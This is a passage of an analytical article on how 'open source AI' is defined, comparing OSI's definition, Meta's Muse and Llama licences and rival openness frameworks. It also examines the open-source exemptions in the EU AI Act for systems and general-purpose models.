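The revenue limit covers far more companies than the old user threshold. A supermarket chain with annual sales of $250 million has far fewer than 700 million users, but it would need Meta's agreement before putting Muse Spark Open into its shopping app. Lambert notes that the licence does permit internal research and applications. With the condition on outputs, Meta also takes back some of what it conceded with Llama 3.1. Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. That may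 well happen, but Meta could start enforcing the licence more strictly at any time.

In 2024 the analyst Andy Thurai predicted that Meta would never release a model that met OSI's definition, because its rivals could then use the model for free. Rivals can use Muse Glimmer, a small model, for free, but Meta put commercial limits on the large one and kept its most capable model, Muse Wonder, closed. So by late 2026 Meta was labelling its main open release more accurately than it had labelled Llama, but restricting its commercial use more tightly.

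### A threshold or a matter of degree

OSI holds that a system either is open source or is not. Stefano Maffulli, OSI's executive director when version 1.0 appeared, drew this on a slide as a gate with "Degrees of deprivation" on one side and an "Explosion of freedom" on the other. In OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), he compares AI with the operating systems Linux and BSD, which both count as open source although their licences differ a good deal.

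The rival view is that openness comes in degrees. A group of researchers and company employees set it out in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, in 2026. Mark Surman, one of the group, explains in Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* that their framework examines data, code, weights and documentation separately and treats openness as "a gradient rather than a binary". The framework deliberately sets no single level of openness as correct for every system. The group also argues that a model's safety depends on the safeguards and governance around it, so nobody can judge the risk from the openness of the weights alone.

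The Linux Foundation's 2024 Model Openness Framework combines the two approaches. It sorts models into three classes. The lowest requires the weights, the architecture and basic documentation, the middle one adds the code for training and running the model, and the highest adds the training data. A component counts only if it has an open licence, so Llama 4's licence would keep it out of even the lowest class, whereas a well-documented release under Apache 2.0 could qualify.

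Degrees of openness are more useful than a pass or fail to someone choosing a model. Llama 4 fails the OSAID and would still fail under Apache 2.0, although the change of licence would matter greatly to the developer in Lisbon. A company that cannot or will not describe its data gets no credit under the OSAID for improving its licence. But a scale with no minimum lets every company call itself open to some degree, and laws and purchasing rules need a cut-off. The Linux Foundation's approach seems the best of the three, because it rewards partial progress without counting restrictive licences as a kind of openness. Its weakness is that few people outside the field will remember what each class means.

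Amanda Brock, chief executive of the industry body OpenUK and a former OSI board member, would stop applying the label "open source" to whole AI systems. She told FOSS Force in 2025 that openness can be meaningfully defined only for components such as software, data and weights, because each has its own rights and licensing needs. She would keep the existing definitions for software and data and add one for models where there is a gap. OpenUK avoids the phrase "open source AI" wherever it can.

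Brock's approach has the practical advantage that anyone can check whether a set of weights has an Apache licence, whereas most of OSI's volunteer reviewers in 2024 could not find enough documentation to finish their work. But the four freedoms belong to users of the system, who may need several components at once. A user who knows that the weights are open and the data is closed still does not know whether they can find the cause of a bias. The approach would describe Muse Glimmer accurately, but journalists would probably go on calling the whole model open source.

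### Whether the definition reduced open-washing

Bruce Perens told FOSS Force that open-washing was the problem before the definition and, judging by the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) own anniversary report, was still the problem a year later. He added that most AI vendors, especially Meta, had not accepted OSI as an authority. OSI conceded in 2025 that many people still used "Open Source AI" to mean "open weights only", but noted that the makers of Granite and DeepSeek R1 were releasing more of their training code and infrastructure.

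Brock goes further and thinks the definition made matters worse. She had seen a Meta-sponsored report with its own invented definitions of open-source AI and open-source software, and she blamed the OSAID for encouraging this. The timing weakens her argument, since Meta was calling Llama 2 open source 15 months before version 1.0 of the OSAID existed.

OSI has little power to stop any of this. It can enforce its own certification marks, but nobody owns the words "open source".

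Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports the most recent count, made in August 2026, which found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the "data recipe" OSI asks for. The finding applies only to well-known models, and the wider field includes fully open ones such as Olmo 3. It also can't show a trend since Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's 2024 study, which examined a different set of systems. The report itself illustrates the confusion over what "open" means. The Mozilla Foundation endorsed the OSAID, yet the report has "open source AI" in its title and uses "open" to mean downloadable weights unless it states otherwise. It also prints the ten points of the Open Source Definition for software as "the OSI definition", though those points require no data recipe.

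Companies have changed what they call their models more than what they release. Meta called Llama "open source" but described Muse Spark Open as "open-weight", a term OpenAI had used for gpt-oss in 2025. OSI's campaign may have contributed to this change, but so may the policy debate of 2026, in which companies and officials used the term "open weights". Journalists have been slower to change. SiliconANGLE explained in October 2024 why Llama did not meet OSI's definition, but called Muse Glimmer "open-source" in a headline in August 2026.

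OSI now uses the newer term too. Its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) sorts models into closed, open-weight and open source by which components people can obtain, but doesn't consider the licence. It would therefore class both Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open as open-weight, although the supermarket chain could put the first in its app immediately and would have to negotiate with Meta to use the second. The draft Open Weight Definition would separate them because it also tests the licence. Until companies adopt something like it, they can use "open-weight" to obscure a restrictive licence, much as Meta used "open source" for Llama.

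## Open-source exemptions in AI law

The European Union's AI Act has fewer requirements for developers who release their work as free and open source, so a company that can claim the label in Europe avoids some paperwork. The Act has its own criteria for the label. The EU adopted it in June 2024, four months before the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID).

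Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists open-source exemptions for complete AI systems (Article 2(12)), components that other companies build into high-risk products (Article 25(4)), and general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks (Articles 53(2) and 54(6)). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act that July. It left the exemptions for systems and general-purpose models unchanged and kept the one for components, but changed some of the surrounding rules. It does not mention the OSAID either.

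### Complete systems

A system is a finished product, such as a chatbot, and a model is the trained component inside it. The EU AI Act does not apply to systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited by Article 5, or covered by Article 50, which requires developers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video as artificial. The law firm Orrick's guide, *The EU AI Act* (2024), calls this exemption "surprisingly limited".

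Most systems that the Act closely regulates fall under one of these exceptions. Whatever the licence, a program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, and the maker of an image generator must mark its pictures. The maker of an open-source spam filter does benefit, but mainly by avoiding light general duties, such as supporting its staff's AI literacy.

The 2026 amendment narrowed the exemption further. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has also prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A developer may not release a system for either purpose. It also may not release a system that people can foreseeably and repeatedly use to produce such material "without requiring significant technical modification", unless the developer has built in reasonable safeguards.

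That condition will be hard to apply to open releases, because users can fine-tune a downloaded image model until its safeguards stop working. The original developer may be liable for what users do with the model if regulators regard this fine-tuning as a routine step, but is unlikely to be if they regard it as significant modification. The corrective measures described in the amendment's preamble need only be reasonable given how the developer distributed the system, and the preamble mentions open-source releases as an example.

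### General-purpose models

Llama, OLMo and most of the other models in the dispute over the OSAID are general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally put a model in this class if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Article 53 of the Act gives the providers of such models four main duties:

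- Keep technical documentation about training and testing, and show it to regulators on request.
- Give documentation to companies that build the model into their own products.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the opt-outs of rights holders.
- Publish a summary of the content used for training.

Article 54 adds that a provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it.

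An open-source provider does not have to produce either kind of documentation or appoint a representative. To qualify, it must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and usage. According to the European Commission, the usage information must at least cover the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and what developers need to integrate it. The provider does not have to release its training code or describe its data in the detail the OSAID requires.

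The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory because, according to Recital 104, an open-source release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or about compliance with copyright law. Lawmakers addressed this problem, which later divided OSI from its critics, through a separate duty instead of a stricter definition of open source. The duty also applies to closed models, which no definition of open source could cover.

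The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models. Providers of these models must fulfil every duty above and also evaluate the models' risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. By that estimate, training the larger Apertus 1.5 model, which has 70 billion parameters, on 17 trillion tokens took about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. Training a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3.1, on the same amount of data would take about four times the threshold. The OSAID has no size limit, but a developer who published every document and line of code behind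 such a model could still lose the exemption.

Most people who fine-tune models have none of these duties. The Commission treats them as providers only if their modification uses more than about a third of the computing used to train the original, and it believes few modifications currently do. If they do become providers, their documentation and training summary need only cover what they changed.

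### How the Commission reads "free and open-source"

The Commission's guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models and will follow its own interpretation. The guidelines' section on open source cites neither OSI nor the OSAID, though many of its conclusions about licences match theirs.

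The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and it fails if any of these rights is missing. The Commission gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- limits to research or non-commercial use
- bans on redistribution
- a requirement for further permission above a certain number of monthly users
- a requirement for separate commercial licences for particular uses

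The condition on monthly users matches Meta's 700-million-user rule for Llama, although the guidelines do not mention Meta in that passage. Developers may ask for credit and require modified versions to carry the same terms, which OSI also allows.

Unlike OSI, the Commission accepts specific restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate and do not single out particular groups. For example, the Commission might accept a standard permissive licence with an added ban on using the model to control railway signals, but OSI would not. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* (2024) points out that developers share a substantial proportion of models under "responsible AI" licences with restrictions of this kind. Some of those models may therefore qualify for the exemption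 even though their licence alone makes them fail the OSAID.

The Commission is stricter about payment. A provider loses the exemption if it lets academics use the model for free but charges businesses, requires people to buy support to get access, or offers the model only on its own website and shows paid advertisements there. Collecting personal data from people who download the model also counts as payment, unless the provider uses the data only for security. Providers may sell optional services, and the payment rules do not apply to transactions between very small firms. The OSAID has no comparable rules about advertising or registration forms.

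The Act and the OSAID also differ over what it means to be free to study a model. Recital 102 accepts a licence that lets people "run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve" a model, wording close to the Free Software Foundation's four freedoms. But the Act treats studying mainly as a matter of permission, so a provider can let people study a model and still withhold the training code and most of the information about the data.

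### Four models under both tests

The comparison below assumes that the three general-purpose models are on the EU market and took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train. The hospital's model is the hypothetical bone-cancer detector, trained on patient records that the hospital cannot release.

| Model | OSAID | EU exemption for general-purpose models | Duties the provider is spared | Duties that remain |
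|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo (fully open) | Passed OSI's 2024 review | Qualifies | Both kinds of documentation; EU representative | Copyright policy; training summary |
| Muse Glimmer (open weights, Apache 2.0) | Fails, because Meta withholds too much about its training | Qualifies if Meta publishes the architecture and usage information | Both kinds of documentation; EU representative | Copyright policy; training summary |
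| Llama 4 (open weights, restrictive licence) | Fails on its licence and its missing components | Does not qualify, because of its licence | None | All of the duties in Articles 53 and 54 |
| Hospital model | Passes if the hospital releases the weights and code and fully describes the records | Does not apply, because the model has only one narrow use | Agreements with companies that use the model as a component | High-risk rules, if the hospital offers a complete diagnostic system |

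The two tests differ most clearly on Muse Glimmer, since Meta would get the same legal benefit as the makers of OLMo while revealing far less. Llama 4 fails both tests. Under the guidelines, its problems include the user threshold and Meta's refusal to give developers based in the EU any rights to the model. The Commission lets providers verify who is downloading a model but not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

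If the hospital offers a finished diagnostic tool, the tool would probably be high-risk as a medical device, even under an open-source licence. The 2026 amendment postponed the rules for such products until 2 August 2028. If the hospital publishes only the model, Article 25(4) exempts it from having to agree in writing to give information and technical help to a manufacturer that builds the model into a scanner.

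According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission's enforcement powers over these providers took effect on 2 August 2026, but models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Llama 4, released in April 2025, gets this extra time, but Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, does not, so Meta needed either to qualify for the exemption or to have its documentation ready at release.

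### OSI's case to lawmakers

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) set its October 2024 deadline partly because EU regulators might otherwise write their own definition. OSI now argues that lawmakers should use the OSAID. Jordan Maris, its EU policy analyst, made this argument at a 2025 conference in Amsterdam, and OSI published a summary.

Maris argues that somebody has to decide what "open source" covers because governments are writing AI laws with special provisions for it. *Zooming in on AI*, from the law firm A&O Shearman, likewise says that a definition shared across jurisdictions would be highly beneficial, because the label can exempt developers from burdensome requirements.

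OSI also argues that, without a clear definition, companies will use "open source" as a marketing term and claim exemptions for restricted models. The EU AI Act justifies its exemptions by the contribution that open source makes to research, innovation and growth. A model whose licence bars competitors or large businesses contributes less to all three. This reasoning is sound, but the Commission's guidelines already exclude models with user thresholds, research-only terms or separate commercial licences, and they do so without relying on the OSAID. OSI can still object that guidelines are easier to change than a law and that a court might reject them.

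The OSAID would add most to the Act's exemption in its requirements on training data and code. OSI argues that developers who build on a model need this information to meet their own legal duties, such as checking for bias, copyright problems and poisoned data. The Act's exemption creates an odd result. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on Llama 4 is entitled to documentation from Meta once the transition period ends. If it builds the same chatbot on Muse Glimmer, it gets only the published usage information and the training summary. If the exemption required the OSAID's data information and code, only providers that had already published a full account would be exempt from supplying documentation.

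The problem is smaller for high-risk products. The exemption for components does not cover general-purpose models, so Meta would have to make a written agreement with a manufacturer that put Muse Glimmer into a high-risk system. The 2026 amendment also lets regulators fine companies that break this rule. The gap is larger for narrow models such as the hospital's. A manufacturer that uses one in a scanner has a strong interest in knowing which patients' data it was trained on, but the hospital has no obligation to the manufacturer. Recital 89 only encourages developers of open-source components to provide documentation such as model cards and data sheets. OSI's data requirement would be more useful here than for chatbots, although it might discourage some hospitals from publishing their models.

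OSI also has to show that lawmakers should require a description of the data rather than the data itself. It cites the legal limits on sharing data. It also points out that a large dataset will contain some protected work by accident, and argues that a model should not lose its open-source status when such work is found. The Act is already consistent with OSI's main point, since it does not require open data either.

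### Whether the exemption is worth the argument

One reply to OSI is that the label matters little, because open-source providers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption probably saves the most open developers the least work. OLMo's developers have already published much of what the documentation would contain, so they mainly avoid putting it into the required form and appointing a representative. A company that keeps its training methods secret gains more, because it would otherwise have to describe them to regulators on request. This supports OSI's complaint that the exemption rewards the wrong releases, but it also means a better definition would bring the most open developers little extra benefit.

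A looser definition that accepted Llama's licence would let Meta avoid two kinds of documentation, and regulators would lose the right to see one of them. Adopting the OSAID would remove the exemption from Muse Glimmer and similar open-weight models, and regulators would gain documentation from their makers. If lawmakers also required the training data, regulators would receive still more, although a developer that had described its data fully but could not lawfully share it would lose the exemption. A regulator that mainly wants information therefore has reason to prefer a strict definition, while a government that wants more companies to publish weights may prefer the present rule.

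The OSAID would also be difficult to administer. An official can read a licence in an afternoon, but would need technical help to judge whether a description of the data is detailed enough. A law would have to refer either to version 1.0, which OSI is now reconsidering, or to whatever version is current, which would let a private US organisation change the scope of a European exemption.

The OSAID may be more useful as a model for the training summary that every provider must publish. Open Future suggested this in 2024, when it called the definition's data requirements an important reference point for the Act's transparency rules. It had drafted a template for the summary with Mozilla and several open-source developers. A more detailed summary would help people who use Muse Glimmer, Llama 4 or a closed model, without anyone first having to decide which of them is open source.

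OSI wants European lawmakers to separate open source from open weights, but in the United States it is campaigning for more of both. In September 2026 it joined the Open Forum for AI, a group led by Carnegie Mellon University, in supporting calls for the country to develop more open models. The Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) argues that such models promote competition through local control and lower costs. In its statement, the group asks for more investment and for collaboration between industry, universities and government. OSI led the policy work, which set out the benefits of open-source AI and open-weight models compared with closed ones.
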